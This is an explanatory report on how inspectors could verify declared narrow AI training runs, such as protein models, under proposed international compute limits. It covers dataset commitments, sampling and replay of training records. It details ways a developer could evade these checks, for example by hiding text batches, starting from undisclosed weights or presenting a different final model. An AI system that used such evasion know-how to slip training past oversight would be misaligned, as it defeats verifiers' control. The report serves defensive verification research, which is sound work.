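# Verifying the training data and purpose of declared narrow AI training runs

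## What a declared narrow training run is and what a verifier has to check

Verifying a declared AI training run means checking, from outside, what a developer reports about how it trains a model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification generally as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and lists the properties of a training run among the claims it could cover. The need for such checks comes largely from proposals to halt or cap large AI training. These proposals usually exempt narrow models, which are built for one scientific or practical domain, such as proteins, weather or medical images, and not for general language or reasoning tasks. A developer that wants the exemption declares in advance which data it will use, what it will train the model to do, how large the model is and how much computing the work will take. A verifier,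 such as a rival government or an international inspectorate, then has to decide whether to believe the declaration.

### How training works

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights. Training sets the weights. To train a protein model, the developer collects many protein sequences, each a string of letters that stand for amino acids. The training program hides some letters in each string, and the model estimates them. A formula called the objective scores the errors as a single number. The program then works out which small change to each weight would reduce that number, makes the changes and moves on to the next batch of sequences. A long run repeats this step many thousands of times. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of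 work.

A run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplying two numbers. Larger models and more data both raise the count.

Almost nothing in this procedure is specific to proteins. If the developer replaces the protein sequences with web pages, largely the same program on the same chips produces a language model, and the number of FLOP can be identical. The FLOP count therefore measures the size of a run but doesn't identify the data it used.

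### The draft agreement

No international agreement limiting AI training is in force. A detailed picture of what one might contain comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. For MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full text, article by article, with the United States and China as the leading parties. Its limits depend on the total compute of a run:

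| Compute of the run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval necessary |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval on site, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, unless a carve-out applies |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the same figures. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

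In the middle band, a state must report each run, before it starts, to a Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that the agreement would create. The report contains all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The inspectorate's staff get supervised access to the data, with a log of who looked at what. They can ask for checkpoints, including the final model, at any time and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. American and Chinese inspectors present at the facility must approve the run in writing before training begins, and either side can refuse.

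Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. A compute limit applies to large protein models as well as large chatbots. They are concerned about general ability and want medicine and science to keep the benefits of AI, so the draft has two provisions for narrow work. One permits and encourages research on particular applications, among them drug discovery, medical diagnostics and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The other, the carve-out clause in the article on training, lets the inspectorate authorise activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, either above the 10²⁴ ceiling with oversight or in the middle band with a presumption of approval.

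The procedure for granting a carve-out has changed. An earlier text on the website If Anyone Builds It required a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body. Under the November 2025 text, the inspectorate decides, and any Council member, initially just the United States and China, can veto the decision. The earlier text also treated 30 days of silence from the inspectorate as approval of a run in the middle band, while the newer text requires written consent from both sides' inspectors. A rival state therefore has a direct say in whether a narrow run goes ahead, and its inspectors need grounds to approve it.

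Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but judges that strong, mutually binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only five include any technical audit of declared runs, whether by cryptographic proof of how the training went or by rerunning declared work.

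### A protein model as a test case

Suppose a developer declares a training run for a protein model at about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is right at the draft's ceiling, so the developer applies for a carve-out, arguing that the model will help with drug discovery. On 1,000 H100s working at half their peak 16-bit rate, the run would take a little over three weeks. According to the declaration, the model will start from random weights and learn to predict hidden amino acids, using only a database of protein sequences. The verifier suspects that some batches will contain ordinary text, so that the developer also ends up with a partly trained language model.

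If one per cent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run went into text, that would be 10²² FLOP, the size of run at which the draft's reporting duty begins. Scher and colleagues regard models trained at that scale, with 2025 methods, as innocuous so far. Ten per cent would be 10²³ FLOP, the draft's limit on further training of an existing model. These figures measure compute rather than ability, and a model that divides its capacity between proteins and prose may be worse at prose than a dedicated one. They still suggest that a verifier needs to be able to detect text when it takes up somewhere between one and ten per cent of the compute.

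### Five claims in one declaration

A declaration of this kind bundles together five claims, and a developer could tell the truth in four and lie in the fifth:

1. The run used the declared data.
2. It used no other data.
3. It started from the stated weights.
4. It pursued the stated objective.
5. The weights that the developer presents at the end are the ones that the run produced.

The starting weights matter because a developer can begin the run from a model already trained on language. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many were public. The draft counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as further training, for which the limit is lower, at 10²³ FLOP. A protein run of 10²⁴ FLOP that secretly began from a public language model would exceed that limit tenfold, even if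 every batch contained only proteins.

A verifier has to check the training objective as well as the data, because a developer can declare the data correctly and still misstate the objective. For example, protein databases often include English descriptions alongside the sequences, and a developer who trains the model to predict those descriptions teaches it some English. The verifier also has to check that the final weights it receives are the ones the run produced. If a developer trains two models and presents only the clean one, every later test is worthless because it is run on the wrong model.

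The claim that the run used no other data is the hardest of the five to establish, because it is negative. The developer can support the claim that it trained on the protein sequences by producing them, and the verifier can repeat part of the training and check whether the same weights come out. No comparable test exists for the absence of other data. If the developer left batches of text out of the record, an inspector would see no gap, and an inspector who checks a thousand honest entries learns only about those entries. The verifier has to establish that the record is complete, which requires knowing something about everything the machines did.

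One way to prove that certain operations did not happen is to add up the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 taxonomy of hardware controls, takes this approach: if the declared work accounts for all the arithmetic that the chips performed, they did nothing else. The proof depends on precise measurement, because an uncertainty of five per cent in the total for the protein run leaves 5 × 10²² FLOP unexplained, five times the draft's reporting threshold.

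*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, in which the verifier records a timestamped hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic into and out of a data centre. The developer must later show that its declared work corresponds to that traffic. This helps because the developer can prove a positive claim about a complete recording instead of having to prove a negative. It does not show whether the declared work was itself permissible. It also does not cover chips in other buildings, so a state could pass every check on the protein run and train its language model elsewhere. For the same reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of checking that declared uses are what the developer reports from the tasks of accounting for all use of known data centres and ruling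 out hidden ones.

### Evidence that a hostile state could accept

How strict the checks must be depends on who might be cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume a well-resourced state, and give the example of the United States and China checking each other. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, a party that follows the rules only where it expects to be caught breaking them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes a dishonest trainer that controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. Its only limit is that it cannot break standard cryptography, for example by finding two different files with the same hash.

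Against an opponent like that, most of the evidence a developer would naturally offer is weak. Log files, loss curves and dashboards come from computers that the developer can program to display whatever it likes. Evidence is stronger when the developer had to commit to it before learning which part the verifier would examine, or when it comes from an instrument that the developer could not alter. The verifier can also repeat the computation, but it needs somewhere to do so. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust not to leak information, and admit that this would be difficult to achieve.

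Honest developers also worry about leaks, because training data can include medical records, trade secrets or classified material, and a model's weights are valuable to anyone who can copy them. Baker and colleagues therefore require verification between states to protect models, data and code from theft, and to work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. These requirements are hard to meet together, since the simplest way to convince a suspicious rival is to show it everything. MIRI's draft lets inspectors read the data on site but forbids them to take data or storage devices out of the facility. However, while an earlier version allowed the inspectorate to share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments only after a violation was found, the latest version has it share that information without this condition. A developer of protein models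 would therefore have to expect a foreign government to learn a good deal about its work.

Much of the equipment that could ease this conflict does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research advances substantially, opponents will be able to get around both the checks built into chips and the devices attached to them. But Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for immature technology, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes embedding inspectors inside the laboratories.

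Any check will sometimes flag an honest run as dishonest or pass a dishonest one. The false alarm rate is the share of honest runs it flags, and the miss rate is the share of dishonest runs it passes. Making the check stricter usually lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate. Both errors are serious here, because a miss lets a prohibited model through and a false alarm can lead one nuclear power to accuse another of cheating.

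Even a check with low error rates can produce many false alarms. If ten of 1,000 declared runs are dishonest, a check with a false alarm rate of one per cent and a miss rate of ten per cent will catch nine of them but also flag about ten honest runs, so only about half of its alarms will be correct. Repeating a check makes a false alarm more likely. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a check on the electric current that a chip draws wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of declared work. If a check with that rate took 500 independent readings during a run, an honest developer would have about a 95 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm. The same check was also in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time on undeclared work unrelated to AI, so it could show that a chip was doing something undeclared but not that it was training a model.

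Miss rates are the less trustworthy of the two figures, because researchers measure them on the cheats they thought of, and a state that has read the published test will choose a different cheat. The current-sensing experiment also took its standard of honest behaviour from recordings of the experimenters' own honest runs, whereas a real verifier would need recordings made while the operator had no opportunity to train.

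No check will bring both rates to zero, and arms control has never required it. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz testified on the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. He said that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but defended the treaty's successive layers of inspection as effective. A covert adversary stays honest if the likely penalty outweighs the likely gain, and for the protein run both depend on how much text is added to the training data. A check that misses most diversions of one per cent but catches nearly all of those at ten per cent might be good enough to deter. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the violation it refers to.

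## Committing to a dataset before training starts

A developer that reports its training data in advance could later swap some of the data and claim that the report had always described the new version. To rule this out, the developer commits to the dataset before the run by computing a short value from all of it and giving that value to the verifier. Anyone who later receives the dataset can repeat the computation, and will get a different value if even one letter has changed. Under a procedure like the one in MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese inspectors could copy the value into their written approval, whose date would show that the developer had committed to the dataset by then.

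### Hashes and Merkle trees

The short value comes from a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Its hash of "abc" begins with ba7816bf. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter anywhere in a terabyte of input gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

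A plain hash does not always keep the data secret. If a medical record can take only a few million forms, anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the standard remedy of adding a random number, called a nonce, to the input before hashing. This prevents outsiders from guessing the data, while the developer still cannot change them.

With one hash over a whole dataset, a verifier needs all the records to check any one of them. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. For example, a dataset might have four protein records, A, B, C and D. Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

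1. The developer hashes each record: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C) and d = H(D).
2. It joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair: p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d).
3. It joins the two results and hashes again: r = H(p ‖ q). This last value is the Merkle root, and the developer publishes only that.

Suppose the verifier later asks to see record C. The developer hands over C together with d and p. The verifier computes H(C), joins it to d and hashes the pair to get q, then joins p to q and hashes again. If the result equals the published root, C belonged to the committed set. To pass off another record in its place, the developer would have to find a hash collision somewhere along the path. The verifier sees only hashes derived from A, B and D.

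Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. UniRef90, a public collection maintained by the UniProt consortium, keeps one representative for each group of near-identical proteins. It had 188,848,220 entries in January 2026 (UniProt, 2026). Proving that one entry belongs to the set takes at most 28 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

These commitments depend on the hash function remaining secure. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks, found by an AI model, on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a weakened version of the AES cipher, neither of which is a hash function. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, expects the established hash functions to remain secure, because their designers deliberately left no mathematical structure to exploit and thousands of hours of expert attack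 have produced little. He helped design one of them, so he is not neutral, but his argument does not depend on his authority. He makes an exception for algebraic hash functions such as Poseidon, which many zero-knowledge proof systems use for speed, so SHA-256 is a safer choice for a commitment meant to last for years.

### Committing to a public dataset

If the protein developer trains only on UniRef90, it names the release, puts the records in an agreed order, builds the tree and reports the root. The verifier downloads the same release from UniProt, or takes it from its own archive, and builds the tree again. If the roots match, the verifier has an exact copy of the declared dataset without the developer having sent any of it. The verifier can then take as long as it needs to search that copy for ordinary text.

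The verifier should compute the hashes itself. UniProt lists a hash for each file in its November 2026 release, but it uses MD5, an old function that now lets anyone with a laptop create two different files with the same hash. This is less of a problem for public files, because it is still infeasible to create a second file that matches the hash of one UniProt has already published. But a developer that prepares its own dataset could make two versions with the same MD5 hash, commit to one and train on the other.

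### Why honest hashes fail to match

In practice, honest developers will cause most mismatches. Public datasets change constantly. UniRef90 had 208,005,650 clusters in UniProt's June 2025 release and shrank by about nine per cent in seven months. The probable reason is UniProt's decision, announced in advance (UniProt, 2025), to restrict its main database largely to sequences from selected reference organisms. The AlphaFold Database, a public collection of predicted protein structures, changed even more between versions 4 and 6. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 65.7 million entries added, 39.3 million removed and 276,539 changed. UniProt also warns users of its sequence archive that file names may stay the same from one release to the next while the data differ, so a file's name does not reliably identify its version.

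Old versions of a dataset can also disappear. In late 2025, Matrix Science, which sells protein-analysis software, noticed that the US government's protein collection, nr, no longer seemed to be available as a ready-made sequence file. The last such file dated from February 2024. A verifier that wants to check commitments years later therefore has to keep its own dated copies.

The same release also comes in several formats. In January 2026, UniProt offered Swiss-Prot, the part of its database that experts have reviewed, as an 89-megabyte file of sequences, a 660-megabyte text file of full records and an 891-megabyte XML file, all compressed. Each has a different hash. Even compressing the same file twice can produce different hashes, because the compression program may store the time in its output.

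The usual answer is to convert the data to one agreed form, called a canonical form, before hashing. Genetics already has a standard for this, GA4GH's *Refget Sequence Collections v1.0.0*, which gives a collection of sequences an identifier that anyone can compute from its content, without asking a central authority. *Taming the reference genome jungle* (2025), a preprint on that standard, describes reference genomes with inconsistent names and undocumented differences. For tables of numbers, such as weather records, Dataverse's *Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF)* describes a similar method that gives a table the same fingerprint regardless of which statistics program saved it.

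Both standards serve researchers who trust one another, and at least the second needs changes before a suspicious state could use it. According to Dataverse's *UNF Version 6*, the method by default rounds numbers to seven digits, which hides any difference beyond the seventh, and shortens the SHA-256 hash to 128 bits. A state could find two datasets with the same 128-bit hash in about 2⁶⁴ attempts. Independent programs may also produce different hashes for the same data. The documentation of *unf*, an R package, notes that Dataverse's own version may treat zero values incorrectly.

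The hardest mismatches come from the developer's own processing, because almost nobody trains on a dataset exactly as downloaded. The developer filters out fragments and doubtful entries, removes duplicates, and tokenises the rest, turning letters into numbers the model can process. It often also augments the data by cropping long proteins at random or flipping images. After any of these steps, the root of the training data is completely different from the root of the public release. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this need for an exact match as a key drawback of cryptographic methods, since a trivial change of wording alters the hash without changing the meaning.

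The remedy is to commit to the raw release, the preprocessing code with its settings and random seeds, and the output. The verifier runs the committed code on its own copy of the raw data and checks that the output has the declared root. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol in which a committee audits a provider's training, goes further by fixing the starting model, data order, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision in advance, so the commitment determines every batch. The leaves of the tree can also record how a sample changed. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with tampering in sound-recognition data, each leaf combines a sample's identifier and label with the hashes of both the original recording and the features computed from it, so changing one label changes the root.

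The verifier has to read the preprocessing code as well as run it, because the code can contain data of its own. Anything in the output that does not come from the public input must come from the code, so the code's size limits how much it can add, and a one-megabyte script cannot add gigabytes of novels. This limit fails if the code calls a trained model, for instance to judge which records to keep, because the model's weights may run to gigabytes and a language model could write new text during preprocessing. The developer would then have to commit to that model too, and the verifier would have to ask why a training run on protein data needs it.

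### Private datasets

When a dataset is private, such as a company's own protein measurements or a hospital's scans, the verifier has no public copy to compare it against. The Merkle root commits the developer to specific data but doesn't show what kind of data it is. The root of a million novels looks just like the root of a million proteins, so someone has to inspect the data itself.

The verifier can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. After the developer has handed over the root, the verifier picks positions at random, and the developer shows those records under supervision, each with its Merkle path so that it cannot substitute a cleaner one. A refusal counts as a failure. If a share f of the data is ordinary text, the chance that n random picks all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. At one per cent text, 299 picks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example,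 and 688 picks raise that to 99.9 per cent. At ten per cent text, 29 and 66 picks are enough. These numbers do not grow with the dataset, so a few hundred records out of 200 million can be enough to detect text at these levels, while revealing very little of a company's secrets. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, suggest that the verifier might otherwise hold only hashes, with the data appearing only on a secure cluster that both sides trust.

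The verifier should pick random positions in the data rather than random records, because records can vary widely in length. In the November 2026 release of Swiss-Prot, the average sequence has 363 amino acids and the longest 35,213, UniProt reports. If every record were equally likely to be picked, a developer could put a great deal of text into a few enormous records and probably escape detection. With sampling by position, a record that is a hundred times longer is a hundred times likelier to be picked. Repetition creates the same problem. If text makes up 0.1 per cent of a dataset but the run goes through it fifty times for each pass over the proteins, it accounts for nearly five per cent of the training. The developer therefore has to commit to the full sequence of data the run will use, in order and with every repetition, and the verifier has to sample from that sequence.

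Software can check every record, whereas people can read only a few hundred. The simplest test is a format rule, such as requiring protein sequences to contain only the letters for amino acids and a few codes for uncertain ones, with no spaces or punctuation. This catches prose that was inserted carelessly, but not prose that a developer has rewritten in the permitted letters.

Compression can help detect disguised text because compression programs shrink files by finding regularities, which are also what a model learns from. Rewriting English in another alphabet leaves most of these regularities in place. Strong encryption would remove them, but the model would then learn no English from the data, provided that the verifier tests the data in the form the model receives. However, an ordinary compression program separates English from protein sequences only roughly. Random strings drawn from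 a twenty-letter alphabet take 4.3 bits per letter. The Swiss-Prot sequence file compresses to about 3.5 bits per amino acid, headings included, because related proteins resemble one another, while English takes around 3 bits per letter under the same kind of program. A compressor built on a language model would do far better on plain English, but the verifier might first have to undo the disguise. Nobody appears to have published error rates for such a test on deliberately disguised data.

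Language-detection software finds undisguised prose easily, but it will also pick up the English descriptions in protein databases. The November 2026 release of Swiss-Prot contains 2,833,271 comments, nearly five per protein, of which 505,049 describe what the protein does. Many are stock phrases, but together they are a substantial body of scientific English, attached to only 209 million amino acids. A declaration that names "Swiss-Prot" could therefore mean a file of sequences or a file that also contains a good deal of text. The declaration should list the fields that the run will use, and a verifier worried about language could insist on a version without free text. That version would also be easier to match, because the sequences change much less between releases than the annotations do. The November release added 332 sequences and changed 25, but it revised the annotations of 506,048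 entries, or 88 per cent.

A developer could also prove facts about the composition of its data without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a scheme in which each leaf records a sample's source, licence and preprocessing. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the samples used in each training pass stay within quotas, for example for the mix of languages. The proof only counts labels, so someone still has to check that a record labelled as a protein is one.

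### Comparing one dataset with another

Sometimes the verifier wants to know only whether a private dataset overlaps with another set. Private set intersection, a family of protocols from the 1980s onwards, lets two parties learn which items they have in common and nothing else. A party can abuse this by adding items it does not hold to its set, to learn whether the other party has them. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) addresses this by using Merkle trees to commit both parties to verified sets.

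Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, combines a comparison of this sort with a proof of training. In his example, a bank suspects that another company trained a model on stolen customer records. Both publish commitments to their data, and an auditor learns how the two datasets overlap without seeing the records. The comparison takes 4.5 milliseconds and produces a 20-kilobyte proof per sample, however large the dataset. At that rate, checking as many records as UniRef90 contains would take one machine about ten days and produce nearly four terabytes of proofs, which is affordable for a run that costs millions. The proof of training is much further from use, since Sharma tested it only on simple regression models with up to 23 input variables. The protocol also uses two kinds of commitment and does not yet prove that both refer to the same data, a gap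 that Sharma calls the highest priority for future work.

For a protein run, the choice of comparison set matters a great deal. The verifier could bring a list of forbidden texts and demand proof that none of them appears in the training data, but light rewording would defeat this check because the hashes would no longer match. *Training Witnesses*, which hashes each batch during training so that a verifier can later check whether any given fragment was among the data, has the same limit. The verifier could instead bring a list of approved records, such as every sequence in UniRef, and demand proof that all the training data come from it. An altered record would then fail the test. This would suit a developer that wants to keep its selection of public data secret, but it cannot help with measurements that nobody else has.

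### Signing in practice

The AI industry already signs finished models in much the same way. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a tool for signing models of any size or format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool lists every file of a model with its hash in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest, and users can check their copy of the model against it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue.

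Support for datasets is less developed. Google (2025) named it as a future goal for the same project in April of that year. A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, showed how one manifest could cover both a model and its datasets. A 2026 Internet-Draft by Sharif includes signed statements about training data, but it is one person's proposal, not a standard.

These tools protect an honest developer and its users against tampering by someone else. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the training program checks the Merkle root before loading any data and stops if the root does not match. This defends well against an intruder who has altered the labels, but in a declared run the developer is the suspect and can remove the check. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* claims only that its commitments keep the record intact, not that they prove correct training.

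A commitment therefore proves which dataset the developer named and when, but not that the run used it or used it alone. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains on privately scraped web data before training on the declared set. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could also alternate batches from two datasets and report only one. They propose deriving the run's random seed from the hashes of the data, which ties the declared dataset to one starting point and order of training. They treat undeclared extra batches as a separate problem, to be caught by retraining parts of the run. In the protein case, the developer could commit to UniRef90 correctly, produce a root that matches the verifier's exactly, and still train on web pages every tenth batch.

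## Replaying samples of the training record

If a developer slips web pages into every tenth batch, the final weights differ from those that the committed proteins alone would have produced. A verifier can look for the difference by repeating part of the training. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the batches that the transcript lists next and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The verifier could replay the whole run this way, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers together use for training. Researchers have therefore concentrated on choosing which parts to replay and on finding tests for the rest that need less computing power.

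### Proof of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replay as a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The real owner has the checkpoints and the list of batches, which a thief who copied only the final weights would lack. The paper also considered outsourced training, where a customer wants to know that a contractor did the work. The verifier replays selected steps, and the developer only has to keep extra records. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights to a plausible record would take at least as much computation as honest training.

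That argument applies to thieves and lazy contractors, who cheat to save effort, but a state that hides text in a training run declared as a protein model is willing to do extra work. Later researchers also produced false records that passed the replay check. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness as still unfixed.

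### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues changed the question from how much work the developer did to which data it used. Suppose the developer trains on an ordered dataset D* with settings M*, which include the model design, the objective and the random seeds. The run produces final weights W* and a witness J*, which is the list of checkpoints. A valid proof of training data has to meet two conditions:

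- If the developer reports D*, M* and J* truthfully, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the developer reports a different dataset for the same W*, with any settings and checkpoints that it can feasibly compute, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Here δ₁ is the false alarm rate and δ₂ is the miss rate, and both must be below one half. Nobody can yet prove that a practical protocol meets the second condition, because the theory of how large models learn is too undeveloped. Choi and colleagues instead collected known ways of cheating and designed tests to catch them. They accept that any protocol that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items.

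Their protocol starts by taking away the developer's freedom to choose the random numbers. The developer must compute the seed from the dataset:

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

The items in the dataset are d₁ to dₐ, H and ‖ again stand for hashing and joining, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run the same experiment more than once. One public generator turns the seed into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the data. The developer holds the last items in that order out of training for later tests. The verifier can recompute all of this from the hashes. Changing one letter of one protein changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the entire order. A developer with a finished model therefore cannot tailor a dataset, an order or starting weights to fit it, except by guessing.

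For the replay itself, let W be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, W′ the reported checkpoint at its end, and Ŵ the weights that the verifier obtains. The replay error is

distance(Ŵ, W′) ÷ ½ [distance(W, Ŵ) + distance(W, W′)]

The replay error is the gap between the final weights of the original run and the replay, divided by the average distance the weights moved. If the weights moved ten units in both runs and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 0.01. Even an honest replay rarely gives exactly zero, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The verifier therefore sets a tolerance and requires the error to stay below it in nearly all repetitions.

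### Memorisation tests

Replaying a segment costs as much as training it did, so the verifier can afford to replay only some of them. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test that it can apply to every segment. A model does slightly better on data that it has just trained on than on similar data it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training moves on. They measure the advantage with a memorisation score for an item d and a checkpoint W:

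M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

The loss is the error score that training is meant to reduce, so a positive M means the model performs better on d than on comparable new data. The change in M from the checkpoint before a segment to the checkpoint after it is more informative than M alone. If the transcript is accurate, the items in a segment should show their largest rise in M across that segment.

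To test the declared order, the verifier finds the median jump across the whole training set and counts how many items from the segment exceed it. If the model had not just trained on those items, about half would exceed it. The probability that at least 65 out of 100 would do so by chance is about 0.2 per cent.

The jump also gives a limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier picks a cutoff that ten per cent of the held-out items fall below. Items that the developer skipped behave like held-out items, so about ten per cent of them fall below it too. If only three per cent of the segment's items do, the developer skipped at most 30 per cent of the segment, since 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. In general, the upper bound is

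share of the segment's items below the cutoff ÷ share of held-out items below the cutoff

The estimate is an upper bound because some items the model trained on also fall below the cutoff and raise it. The derivation assumes that the skipped items are a random selection from the segment, but a cheating developer could choose them non-randomly. In practice, the estimate was sometimes slightly below the true figure. A high estimate gives the verifier a reason to replay the segment, but does not prove that the developer skipped anything.

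Put together, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier recomputes the seed, confirms that the starting weights match it, and confirms that the last checkpoint is the model that the developer presented.
2. For each segment, it measures the loss on a small sample of the data and applies the tests for order and for skipped data.
3. It looks for sudden changes in the loss on held-out data and for segments in which the weights moved unusually far.
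4. It replays every suspicious segment, along with some chosen at random.

Choi and colleagues tried this on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. A sample of one per cent of the data was enough to show the jump, and also enough for the bound on skipped data to consistently separate honest segments from those in which the developer had skipped as little as five per cent. The tests also detected records spliced together from two different runs, because the weights changed abruptly at the join and the model after the join showed no memory of the data before it.

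They also examined Pythia, a family of language models whose makers published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models, across sizes from 70 million to one billion weights. In the smallest model it had become faint by the end of training, but in the largest it was still clear in the last few checkpoints.

The memorisation tests use about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. Each sampled item requires about four measurements of loss, and each measurement takes about a third as much compute as training on the item, so a one per cent sample comes to 4 × 1% × ⅓. If the run has only 18 segments, replaying one adds another 5.6 per cent.

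All these tests used language models, but the developer of a scientific model may go through a limited set of proteins dozens of times. The model will then already have trained on every item before a segment begins, and the jump may be too small to measure. Choi and colleagues still found the effect in a GPT-2 run with two passes over the data, but they warn that models trained for many passes on less data may need different tests. Their protocol also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from data that its own actions generate. The developer cannot hash such data in advance because they do not exist yet.

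### Added data

Memorisation tests do not help verify that the developer used no other data, which is the claim that most worries the verifier of a protein run. The tests measure how well a model remembers a given item, and the verifier has no copy of the undeclared text to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 per cent more data to one segment, the memorisation results did not change.

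But extra training does move the weights further. In another test, they added computer code amounting to five per cent of one segment of the web-text run, and the weights moved noticeably further in that segment than in its neighbours. The same happened when they added 50 per cent more web text. They repeated the experiment on the first, tenth and last segments with four random seeds. Each segment held about 490 million tokens, so the added code was roughly 25 million tokens, or 0.3 per cent of the whole run. That is less than the one to ten per cent that a verifier needs to detect in the protein run.

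This is encouraging, but the experiment put all the code in one place, where it stood out. Choi and colleagues did not set a threshold for how far a segment may deviate before the verifier should act, so the test's false alarm and miss rates have not been measured. English differs more from protein sequences than code does from web pages, so it might move the weights more, but Choi and colleagues did not test a scientific model.

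A developer could try to keep the distance normal by dropping as much declared data as it adds, but the test for skipped data would then flag the segment. It could also spread the added text evenly over the run so that no segment stands out, but then every segment of the record would be false, and replaying even a few at random should expose it. Modest additions to a few segments escape detection because they are too small to produce a spike and too rare for a random replay to find. Choi and colleagues add that false training settings might disguise a larger addition, and they leave that problem open.

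*Training Witnesses* found in its own comparison that a memorisation check did not reliably detect added sequences. It proposes instead fingerprinting the weights after every training step and immediately replaying a random one per cent of steps. This caught nearly all additions large enough to corrupt a model, and it slowed the training of a two-billion-weight model by at most 19 per cent. However, a program on the developer's own machines produces the fingerprints and random draws, and the method assumes that the developer cannot forge what the program does. The researchers built the method for a public leaderboard, where that assumption may be reasonable, but a rival state would have little reason to believe it.

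### How many segments to replay

Drawing segments at random follows the same arithmetic as sampling records from a private dataset. If a share s of the segments is false and a replay always exposes a false one, k replays catch the developer with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

This gives the following numbers of replays, almost regardless of the length of the run:

| False segments | Replays for a 95% chance of detection | Replays for a 99% chance |
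|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

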